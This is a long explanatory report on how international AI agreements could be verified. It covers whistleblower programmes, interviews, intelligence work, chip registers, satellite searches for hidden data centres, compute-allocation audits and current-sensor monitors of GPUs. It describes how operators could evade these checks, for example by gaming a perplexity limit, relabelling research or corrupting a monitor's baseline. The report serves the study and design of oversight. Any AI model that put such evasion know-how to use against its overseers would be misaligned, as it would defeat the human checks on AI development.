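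Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, where their joint declaration with Putin included no verification measures. On AI, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work. Even with an explanation, the promise would be hard to verify, because a missile launched on a general's decision looks the same from a satellite as one launched on a computer's, and neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors into its command posts.

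Some officials want much more than this. On 23 November Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The American government had already rejected the idea. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Secretary-General cannot oblige any state to negotiate, and the United States can veto a binding resolution in the Security Council. A year would be quick even with American support, since the inspection rules for chemical weapons took more than a decade to negotiate.

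### What a limit should measure

None of the three agreements limits how capable a model may be or how much computing may go into it. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a series of agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

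Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to every piece that might come next. Testers then look up the probabilities p₁, p₂ … it gave to the N pieces that really did come next:

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

If a model gave the right pieces probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, its perplexity would be the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. The model would be as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely pieces. A model that gave 0.5 every time would score 2, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Because a lower score means better prediction, an agreed limit would be a minimum score, below which a developer would have to prove its safeguards.

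A limit on perplexity could appeal to a verifier because perplexity is a single number that a tester could measure on secret passages without seeing the weights. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's own figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate. But in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

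In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This can make it a far better programmer without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company that had reached the perplexity limit could keep improving its models this way. An operator could also game the limit without much skill, by making the tested model spread its probabilities more evenly. If the model gave the right piece of text a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.5, its perplexity would rise from 2 to 2.5, above a permitted minimum of 2.2, while its first choice at every step stayed the same.

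Kaplan's objections to using perplexity alone are strong. A limit on training operations would at least cover reinforcement learning, which runs on the same chips, and an operator could not lower the count by making the finished model look worse. But an operations limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve, a problem that measuring ability directly is supposed to solve. An agreement could use the operations count to decide which models need testing, and a broad set of tests, including perplexity, to decide what safeguards each model needs.

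### Which agreements have a second layer

Of the three agreements, only the White House Accord has a definite second layer of checks, and it is limited. An outsider will review each company's controls, but the company chooses the outsider, and no other government takes part. Under the Paris Declaration, a second layer depends on national authorities setting standards and on developers finding evaluation appropriate. The US–China channel has no second layer, so each government must rely on its own intelligence services. METR's review was more thorough than any check the three agreements guarantee, and none of them required Anthropic to allow it.

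All of these checks start from what a company or government has chosen to present. None of the agreements requires anyone to list data centres or report the size of training runs. A state that ran a huge training job at a hidden site would not breach any of them.

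## The RAND working paper's six kinds of check and how they combine

The agreements of 2026 let companies and governments decide most of what outsiders see. In their working paper of July 2025, Baker and colleagues planned for a much less cooperative government, one that is determined to cheat and can order its own companies to help. They identified six kinds of check that could still catch it. Three depend on equipment in or around the AI chips and three on people.

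### Two goals and four subgoals

The two goals are to verify that declared uses of large-scale compute comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. For declared uses, the verifier must confirm that the operator did the work it described (subgoal 1A) and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require, such as a passing score on a safety test (1B). For undeclared uses, the verifier must rule out extra work in declared data centres (2A), and hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips (2B). These four subgoals match the four ways the state with three declared data centres could cheat.

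Some rules need only one subgoal. A cap on the computing power a state may own requires only 2B, because what the chips are doing doesn't matter. A company's promise to serve customers with a particular model rather than a cheaper one requires only 1A. A ban on certain training runs is much harder to verify, because the verifier has to show that no such run is happening anywhere.

| Kind of check | How it works | Main weakness |
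|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | AI chips sign records of what they run | Attackers can probably break the features in current chips |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides record data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals | Small jobs can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations on purpose | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
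| Staff interviews | Staff give violations away by accident | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on each other | Other countries cannot check the findings |

Each kind of check is meant to cover all four subgoals by itself, so a state that used several could rely on the others if one failed. Baker and colleagues list another 15 methods, including satellite images and financial audits, only as supplements, because they cover too little or are too easy to evade. Evading them can still be risky. For example, a state that built a data centre under water to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that know how, whose staff could reveal the project.

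### Whistleblower programmes

Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Those lists probably leave out many others who could notice a violation. Researchers would know if a declaration misdescribed their work, and builders, electricity suppliers and purchasing staff would know about an unlisted data centre.

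An anonymous web form would not be safe enough for these people, because their government may have tampered with their computers or put cameras over their desks. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator should regularly send relevant employees to a nearby office guarded by the verifier. Every visit would be the same length, so anyone watching the door could not tell who had reported something. The operator might send impostors, so the verifier would look up the visitors' publications and test whether they had the knowledge their jobs require.

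At the office, employees would read the parts of the operator's declaration that concern their work. An employee who knows of no violation may still notice that the declaration describes a project wrongly. Representatives of both sides would supervise, but only the employee would see the screen. The verifier would take away a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file, to confirm that the employee had read the same declaration the operator submitted elsewhere. Employees could describe a suspected violation but could not hand over weights, data or code.

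Money might encourage more whistleblowers to speak. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that the SEC has paid out more than 2 billion dollars since 2010. The SEC also has to sort through many useless tips. In the 2024 financial year it received about 25,000 tips and rewarded 47 people. Its formula would be hard to copy in a treaty because a state that broke an AI agreement might never pay a fine, so the other members would probably have to fund the rewards.

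Protecting whistleblowers is harder still. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers studied suffered retaliation, and at least four received death threats. (Mauricio Baker also led the RAND paper.) Only four had sought anonymity, and two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, lost it after leaking American government secrets. American whistleblower laws go back decades, but Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, describe their "strongly varying degrees of effectiveness".

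A law against dismissing whistleblowers does little good if the government that would enforce it is breaking the agreement. Beri and Baker therefore suggest witness protection and special American visas for foreign informants, and Scher would extend asylum to whistleblowers' families. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would provide protection and asylum. It notes that nothing in the nuclear safeguards system protects an informant from their own government. But asylum helps only people who can leave, and a government running a secret project could take away its staff's passports.

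### Interviews

Interviews may expose a hidden project even if no employee means to reveal it. The verifier could ask many employees the same narrow, agreed questions and compare their answers with one another and with the declaration. Staff hiding a project have to keep their false answers consistent, and one of them may make a mistake.

The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit, but how much staff reveal depends heavily on what they have to fear. In Syria, inspectors learned much more after Assad fell and former weapons experts could speak under a government that wanted the truth to come out.

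Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the inspectors. This would protect the researcher from bullying, but few people would reveal a state secret in front of an official from that state, so private visits to the verifier's office would still be necessary.

Scher also proposes research into better lie detection and thinks even an unreliable signal could show inspectors where to look further. The CIA already requires polygraph tests for all its staff, although scientists have not established that the tests work for screening. Baker and colleagues agree that a dependable lie detector would make interviews much stronger, but they advise against developing one because governments could abuse it. Their caution seems right, because a machine developed to test perhaps a few thousand researchers under an AI agreement could let a police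 state test everyone.

### National intelligence

Spying doesn't require the operator's consent. Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computers. They can also trace payments, which might reveal that someone is renting chips or hiring researchers. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies.

Baker and colleagues would leave intelligence gathering to states, because an international agency with its own spies would create new risks for every member. Countries with weak intelligence services could rely on the rivalry between strong ones, since the United States and China each have good reason to catch the other cheating. The draft treaty would have each of the two run its own verification effort, built on its intelligence services. *Article X* from If Anyone Builds It, also a draft treaty text, would forbid members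 to interfere with each other's national technical means, as New START did.

The main drawback is that other countries cannot easily check what an agency reports. An agency that explains how it knows something may lose its source, the same risk that discourages challenge inspections. Agencies also make mistakes. Before the 2003 war, American and British intelligence wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. AI research may be harder to find than weapons programmes were, because its only bulky inputs are chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few chips.

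### Why their strength is hard to estimate

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates human intelligence, including whistleblowers and interviews, as highly feasible in less than a year. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find covert projects. Neither gives a detection rate, and Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective all three human checks are.

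If *n* people know about a violation and each has an independent chance *p* of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. That is 95 per cent for 300 people with a 1 per cent chance each, but only 3 per cent for 30 carefully vetted people with a 0.1 per cent chance each. Both sets of numbers are invented but plausible, and a verifier would not know which was closer to the truth.

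Beri and Baker's cases cannot show how often wrongdoing goes unreported, because they come from lists of well-known whistleblowers and so include only people who spoke up and were heard. The cases do suggest that whistleblowers may be slow. Where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end date, it typically lasted about three years, whereas a training run can finish in three months. Regular visits to the verifier might shorten the delay.

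Even a very large programme can be kept secret, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. Outsiders cannot see intelligence agencies' methods, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that it is hard to estimate from public information what the agencies could achieve by combining them all.

Automation will probably weaken the human checks. Scher expects that by the time an agreement takes effect, AI systems will do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it. A secret project would then need fewer researchers, though it would still need people to give the orders and build the data centre. Baker and colleagues mention that AI systems could be trained to report violations, but a government could remove that training. The people who removed it would be potential whistleblowers.

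### The arithmetic of combined checks

Several imperfect checks can add up to a good one. Suppose whistleblowers have a 50 per cent chance of exposing a hidden data centre, intelligence agencies 40 per cent and interviews 30 per cent. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. If the three checks are independent, the chance that all of them miss the data centre is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the chance that at least one detects it is 79 per cent.

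But the checks may not be independent. A state could put the project on a closed military base and staff it with a few dozen loyal people who never meet the verifier. That might defeat all three at once. If something like this happens a fifth of the time, the chance of detection falls to 0.8 × 0.79, or 63 per cent.

A shared weakness also limits the total to 80 per cent, however many checks of this sort the verifier adds. Adding a fourth human check with a 50 per cent chance of success would raise the total from 63 to 72 per cent. An equally good check that did not depend on staff, such as a count of chips, would raise it to 82 per cent. Baker and colleagues describe their six kinds of check as "largely independent". That description is most convincing for pairs that combine people with equipment.

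Detection chances combine this way only when the checks cover the same violation. A state that can choose between violations will still pick the one it is least likely to be caught at. In the earlier example, that was building an unlisted data centre. If the three human checks also covered such sites, the verifier's chance of finding one would rise from 20 per cent to about 71 per cent, even with the shared weakness.

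More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of the three has a 1 per cent chance of raising one at any given site each month, 100 sites would produce an average of three false alarms a month, or 36 a year. With one real violation a year, well over nine in ten alarms would be false. The verifier could wait until two checks agreed, which would cut false alarms to about one every three years. But it would also cut the chance of detecting a real violation from 79 per cent to 35 per cent, even if the checks were fully independent.

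It is better to respond to a single alarm with a small step first. Baker and colleagues propose a request for clarification, perhaps through a permanent joint commission like the one that handled disputes over missile inspections. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the verifier can investigate the site more closely, then ask for more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, it could demand that the operator switch off some of its chips during the investigation. Other states could also impose partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a state could not get away with a series of small violations that each looked like a mistake.

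### Unfinished technology and the risk of abuse

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually have all six kinds of check, but that cheaters will probably be able to evade the technical ones until research makes substantial progress. The human checks could start much sooner. They could also help protect the equipment, since a state that wanted to tamper with chips or sensors would need engineers, and one of them might report it.

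Baker and colleagues warn that verification could leak secrets, slow innovation and concentrate information and power. They are particularly wary of checks that also enforce an agreement, such as chips that run only work the verifier has approved, because whoever controlled the approvals could shut down another country's AI industry. They suggest requiring several parties to agree before anyone takes such a step, and exempting small-scale computing. Scher adds that governments could use monitoring to repress opponents or suppress legitimate research, and considers whistleblower programmes among the least dangerous options. A government may still see a foreign body that offers its scientists money and asylum as little different from a foreign intelligence service.

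The RAND paper lists eleven technical problems, along with the need for funding, pilot programmes and attempts by skilled attackers to break the proposals. Most had received little or no work by early 2025, and several have moved since:

- **Network taps.** Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published a design for a device that records fingerprints of everything entering and leaving a data centre.
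- **Analog sensors and models of workloads.** *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests declarations against the electric current that a chip draws.
- **Pilots and attacks.** The hardware firm Amodo is building a trial system on a rack of AI chips, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks the checks and publishes the results, including failures.

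Chip features are less developed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes hardware controls as feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May, says many of the approaches they discussed are not ready for use at scale.

The RAND list omits whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, partly because its authors worked only with unclassified material. Yet states could use these checks first. When Beri and Baker published their study in March 2026, they knew of only one other paper devoted to whistleblower policy for AI.

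## Counting AI chips and accounting for their use

A verifier can count AI chips even if nobody talks, whereas whistleblowers, interviews and spies can reveal only what people know. To judge the state with three declared data centres, its rival needs an inventory of the state's chips and then an account of how they were used. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, explains that compute suits such checks because it is measurable and few companies have much of it. The brief also says that compute is contested, since some countries already restrict exports of key hardware.

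### From the factory to the data centre

The easiest place to start counting is the factory, because so few companies can make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* names the main ones. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory.

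An inspector at the factory could enter each chip's serial number in a register, which would then track the chip through testing, packaging, shipping and installation. Sales and customs records cover many of the same movements, so a false entry in one set of records might conflict with another. The verifier could then draw up a balance similar to the one nuclear inspectors use for plutonium. If the records show that 118,000 AI chips have entered the state, and it can document that it scrapped or re-exported 5,000, it should have 113,000. If its three data centres hold 100,000, it has to explain the other 13,000. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they come in whole units, while some plutonium remains stuck in pipes during processing.

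Inspectors at a data centre could check a random sample of serial numbers instead of reading them all. If 1 per cent of the 100,000 listed chips were missing, a check of 300 numbers would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 100 chips were missing, the chance would fall to 26 per cent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that physical inspections could start at once, with cameras to show that declared chips stay where they are. Such inspections require the state to let foreigners into its data centres.

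A remote location check could replace some of the visits. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal travels both ways. A slow network can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. Several servers in different places can narrow the chip's location to a region without revealing the data centre's address.

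This works only while the key stays secret, since anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that location checks probably need chips that are better protected against tampering. They would also need either new chips or a second processor beside each existing one.

American lawmakers are already arguing about whether such checks are practical. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling to China, would require companies to track advanced chips through inspections, company attestations or location signals. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately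 told him the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Foster wants the bill to pass and the association wants it to fail, so a public trial would be more informative than either statement. Even if the trial succeeded, China would be unlikely to trust a tracking system that an American company runs under American law, and the United States would not trust a Chinese one. Both countries would want to examine the design and help run the servers.

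### The search for undeclared data centres

A register could cover all future chips, but millions are already in use. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. More work could probably trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

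The ceiling is high, because a million chips would do about 3 × 10^27 operations in 90 days under the assumptions used earlier for training runs (a top speed of 10^15 operations a second per chip, used at 40 per cent). Knowing who owns a chip also does not establish where it is. Epoch matched only 15 per cent of the chips to particular data centres, although it looked only for large data centres.

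Another way to find a hidden data centre is to look for its cooling equipment in satellite photographs. Almost all the electricity a data centre uses ends up as heat, which this equipment must remove. The table gives the site descriptions from *How to Catch a GPU* and the time each site would need to reach three possible limits on a training run. Four of the proposals compared would ban training above a fixed size, with limits from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The times assume chips of the speed given above, close to that of Nvidia's H100.

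| Chips at the site | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | As below, but far more of it | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
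| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 289 days | 8 years | 790 years |

Satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts if nobody is trying to hide them. A site of that size needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, and cooling towers can make it stand out because they are rare on such small buildings. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have cooling towers, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. Below 10 megawatts, a site's equipment starts to look like that of other commercial buildings. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

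The search is therefore much more useful for agreements with high limits than for those with low ones. A single site too small for satellites to notice would need at least eight years to exceed a limit of 10^27 operations, but it could exceed a limit of 10^25 in about a month. A building that looks like a supermarket from above could be enough to exceed a limit of 10^24.

The 10-megawatt figure rests on one study of a data-centre classifier, published by Joshua Clymer in 2025. The classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. But four is a very small sample, and a method that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that more effort might find smaller sites.

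Electricity records give a second clue, if the power company cooperates. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data centre's demand stays high and nearly flat. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have high, steady demand, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines. By one estimate, which is probably too low, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. A verifier could compare a list of heavy power users with satellite images and visit the sites that looked suspicious in both.

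Building permits and purchase records can help too. A data centre needs transformers and cooling plant as well as chips, and each order leaves a record with a supplier. Smaller projects leave fewer records and employ fewer people who might talk.

All these limits assume that the owner is not hiding the site, but a state that breaks a treaty will try to hide it. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that searches could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although one at the top of that range would be hard to conceal. Scattered sites are also a problem, because new training methods increasingly let separate data centres train one model together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites with around 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run. Partly for this reason, it recommends tracking the chips themselves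 in preference to looking for buildings.

The two methods also support each other. If a register records every new chip, a hidden site can never receive more chips, and the verifier has to search thoroughly only once, when the agreement begins. The hidden chips would then wear out and fall behind newer ones. But algorithms would keep improving, so the verifier could not just wait for the old chips to fail.

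### Logging what the chips did

An inventory of chips shows how much computing a state could do. To learn how much of that capacity went into training, the verifier also needs a record of how the chips' time was used. The operator keeps a register of every job, and the verifier confirms as much of it as possible. The operator then tries to show that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

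In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American group that forecasts AI progress, proposed accounts of this kind for companies, called verified compute allocation disclosures. They are meant to let a company prove that it is "pacing", or deliberately slowing, its development of more capable models. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any plan for pacing needs them, short of switching the chips off, because a company could otherwise use unmonitored computers to keep doing what it had promised to stop. A week later Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, described how the system would work.

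The company starts by logging every job with its chip-hours, the type of chip and the time. For a research job, the log also records the person responsible, the code and the data, and links to any jobs that the first one started. For a customer's request, it records the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the exchange will be used in later training. It also keeps the text unless an agreement with the customer forbids this.

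Next, the company converts the hours into a common unit, since a new chip can do as much in an hour as an old one does in several. AI systems and staff sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that do not. The company also estimates how much of its hardware was idle, including spares, machines under repair and racks not yet in service.

The company then publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with the conversion rates, the methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Dean and Larsen give two examples of what it might publish.

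| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Improving capabilities | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The disclosure would also describe a sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as *not* improving capabilities. The more compute a project used, the more likely it would be to appear. A misclassified project using 10 per cent of the compute in this category would have about a 96 per cent chance of being in the sample, while one using 1 per cent would have a 26 per cent chance. Readers would still have to recognise from the description that the project was misclassified.

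Finally, an outside auditor checks the disclosure. Lifland divides the work into confirming that the compute the auditor can see matches the published shares, and confirming that there is no other compute. The company's logs are enough for the first check, but the second needs an independent inventory of chips.

Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry legal risk. Companies could begin by putting the disclosures in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and later move them into their financial statements. Directors who could be liable for a false figure would have a reason to check it themselves. Like whistleblower laws, this would do little if the government itself were responsible for the false reports.

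Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have, and to let them monitor such figures. Until that monitoring starts, the figures are a declaration without a second layer of checks.

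### What an error of 6 per cent would allow

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic scheme could verify a slowdown, because companies under a strict limit would have strong reasons to get around it. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under this pressure, but this figure is a forecast and has not been measured in real audits. They also say they are not very confident in any given detail of their proposal.

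It is unclear what the 6 per cent in their headline figure is a share of, and the answer makes a large difference. On the widest reading, it is a share of all the company's compute. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips. Over two weeks, or 336 hours, they provide 33.6 million chip-hours. Six per cent of that is about 2 million chip-hours, equivalent to 6,000 chips running the whole time.

With the same assumptions about speed as before, one chip does 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour (10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600). The 2 million chip-hours amount to 2.9 × 10^24 operations, almost three times the strictest proposed limit on a training run. If the company could use the whole margin every fortnight, it would pass 10^25 operations in about seven weeks but need about 13 years to reach 10^27. A company with a million chips could reach 10^27 in 16 months. The auditor would have to reduce the error to about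 3 per cent to rule out a run of 10^25 operations over 90 days at the smaller company.

The narrower reading is 6 per cent of the capabilities share alone. Dean and Larsen discuss a cap that would let companies spend 15 per cent of their compute on improving capabilities. They roughly estimate that this cap would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration driven by AI doing AI research, by a year if it began in January 2027. On the narrower reading, a company that reported exactly 15 per cent could be spending up to 15.9 per cent, a difference of 900 chips. On the wider reading, it could be spending 21 per cent, two-fifths more than the cap allows.

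Neither amount would ruin a slowdown. A company that had promised to cut its capabilities share from 66 per cent to 15, but only cut it to 21, would still have slowed down a great deal. But errors of this size may be too large for a treaty that bans particular training runs, because 6,000 unmonitored chips could be enough to break it.

Idle hardware makes the margin harder to police. In both published examples, it accounts for 7 per cent of compute, slightly more than the total estimated error. Logs contain no record of work on an idle chip, so an auditor would want separate evidence that the chip was idle, such as a measurement of the power it drew.

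### Which research improves capabilities

The hardest part of the audit is deciding what each job was for. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful. Tests that expose a model's weaknesses help protect the public and help the developer decide what to train next. As a result, two honest auditors with the same complete log could publish different shares.

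Dean and Larsen count work as improving capabilities if it has any positive effect on them, even if it also improves safety. This includes experimenting with algorithms, preparing training data, training more capable models, and running existing models to help with any of these. They admit that they cannot define the boundary precisely, but they think its exact position matters little as long as permitted work cannot do much to improve capabilities.

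Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that slows progress when companies obey it, still works when companies relabel their work, and leads reasonable experts to similar answers about what counts. Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three conditions, but it would leave no compute for safety research or for serving customers, which gives the public access to the models and some knowledge of what they can do. They therefore allow exceptions and accept that the boundaries will be fuzzy. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research through. If the exceptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development caused too many disputes, they would consider dropping them.

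The drawback of this caution is that, under a 15 per cent cap, a safety project that also makes models slightly more useful would compete for compute with the company's most profitable research, and would often lose. A looser rule would protect such projects but make it easier for companies to relabel other research. In the example with pacing, other research takes 11 per cent of compute. If auditors wrongly accepted half of it, the mistake would be 5.5 per cent of all compute, almost as large as the entire estimated error on its widest reading.

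Westover and Sheffield also treat jobs that use very little compute as negligible. This makes the audit manageable, and it is reasonable if progress depends mostly on large experiments. But a small experiment can sometimes lead to a much better algorithm, and Lifland warns that unused software advances could accumulate during a slowdown and cause a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends. Auditors would get little warning of this from compute accounts. Capability tests might reveal the jump, but only after a company had used the new ideas.

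An earlier plan avoids part of the problem by not asking auditors to judge what research is for. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested that companies should spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on serving customers and at least 25 per cent on "transparent" safety work, leaving no more than 5 per cent for everything else. Companies would have to publish the code and results from the transparent work, with limited exceptions, so a company that used it to improve capabilities would give its discoveries to its competitors. Auditors can check whether code has been published much more easily than they can judge what it was meant to achieve. But rival states could read the code too, so a government that feared losing its lead might prefer to have auditors judge the purpose of research, despite the disputes over definitions.

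## Checking declared workloads with current sensors, network taps and reruns

The compute accounts in the pacing plans start from logs that the company writes itself. An auditor can add up the hours, but can't tell from the logs alone whether the company has recorded a training job as customer requests. Detecting that requires evidence from the hardware. Researchers have proposed checks based on the electric current that chips draw, the data they exchange with the outside world, and reruns of their calculations on other chips. The check based on current has been tested most directly.

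### The current a chip draws

The current that an AI chip draws varies with the work it does. In 2026 two research teams trained software to recognise AI training from labelled examples of electrical or other hardware readings. Their programs were right 97 and 98 per cent of the time, but one program's detection rate fell to 43 per cent when training was disguised in a way its examples didn't include. A verifier who relies on examples of cheating therefore has to guess how the operator will cheat.

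Tom Kimpson, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, tried the opposite approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, published in November 2026. The verifier records what permitted work looks like and flags everything else. Kimpson clamped a coil around a supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. The coil picks up changes in the current, so the operator does not have to run monitoring software. He recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip trained a small language model, ran it to answer requests, did unrelated computing or sat idle.

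Inference and idling counted as declared work. Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows, reduced each window to 25 numbers describing the shape of the signal, and fitted a statistical model only to the windows of declared work. The model scores each new window by how unusual it is. Kimpson set the threshold using a second set of recordings of declared work, choosing the score that 5 per cent of those windows exceeded.

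The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained prohibited training, although Kimpson had given it no examples of training. These windows included training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways.

Kimpson also ran the model as a continuous monitor over a day of recordings, raising an alarm whenever three out of five successive windows looked wrong. The recordings contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden in declared inference, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. Kimpson counted all of them as detected, including 47 for which an alarm was already on when the training began. The median delay was 3 seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

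An alarm shows only that the chip is doing something the operator did not declare. When the chip did ordinary computing unrelated to AI, the alarm was on 99.8 per cent of the time. The operator would therefore have to declare every kind of work, and the verifier would have to treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions, much as nuclear inspectors do with an anomaly in a plant's records.

These are strong results for one chip and one model of 168 million weights, which is very small by current standards. A commercial data centre serves many models under changing loads, and the verifier would need recordings of all of them. The five disguises Kimpson tested also did not include the one that had done the most damage to the earlier detectors. Kimpson did not adjust any of the five to beat this particular monitor, whereas a government with good engineers would.

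### When the baseline recording is wrong

The method depends on the baseline, the set of recordings that defines permitted work. Some mistakes in the baseline are too obvious for a verifier to miss. For example, when Kimpson left idle time out of it, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle.

A monitor can fail unnoticed if its baseline is corrupted. Suppose the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording supposedly permitted work. Some of the windows used to set the alarm threshold then contain training, which raises the threshold and lets later hidden training pass. Declared work also sets off fewer alarms than it would with a clean baseline, so the monitor appears to be working perfectly. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding 18 windows of training to 340 without it (90 seconds added to about 28 minutes) cut detection of the best-hidden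 run from 100 per cent to zero.

The verifier can test the monitor by running some training on purpose, but that training has to resemble declared work as closely as a cheater's would. Testing with undisguised training is not enough, because in the same case the monitor still flagged more than 99 per cent of it.

Preventing the corruption would be better, but the verifier has to make the recordings on the operator's own chips while the operator controls the software. Somebody the verifier trusts would have to establish what the chips were running at the time. Nuclear disarmament researchers have a similar problem. They propose to compare each warhead with a "template" recorded from a real one, but they must first show that the template warhead is real. One visit would not be enough either, because a baseline from about four minutes on a single day wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same kind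 of inference on other days.

### From one chip to ten thousand

One false alarm in 8.8 hours would be tolerable for a single chip. But at that rate, 10,000 chips with separate monitors would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour (10,000 ÷ 8.8), or one every three seconds, which is more than any team of inspectors could investigate.

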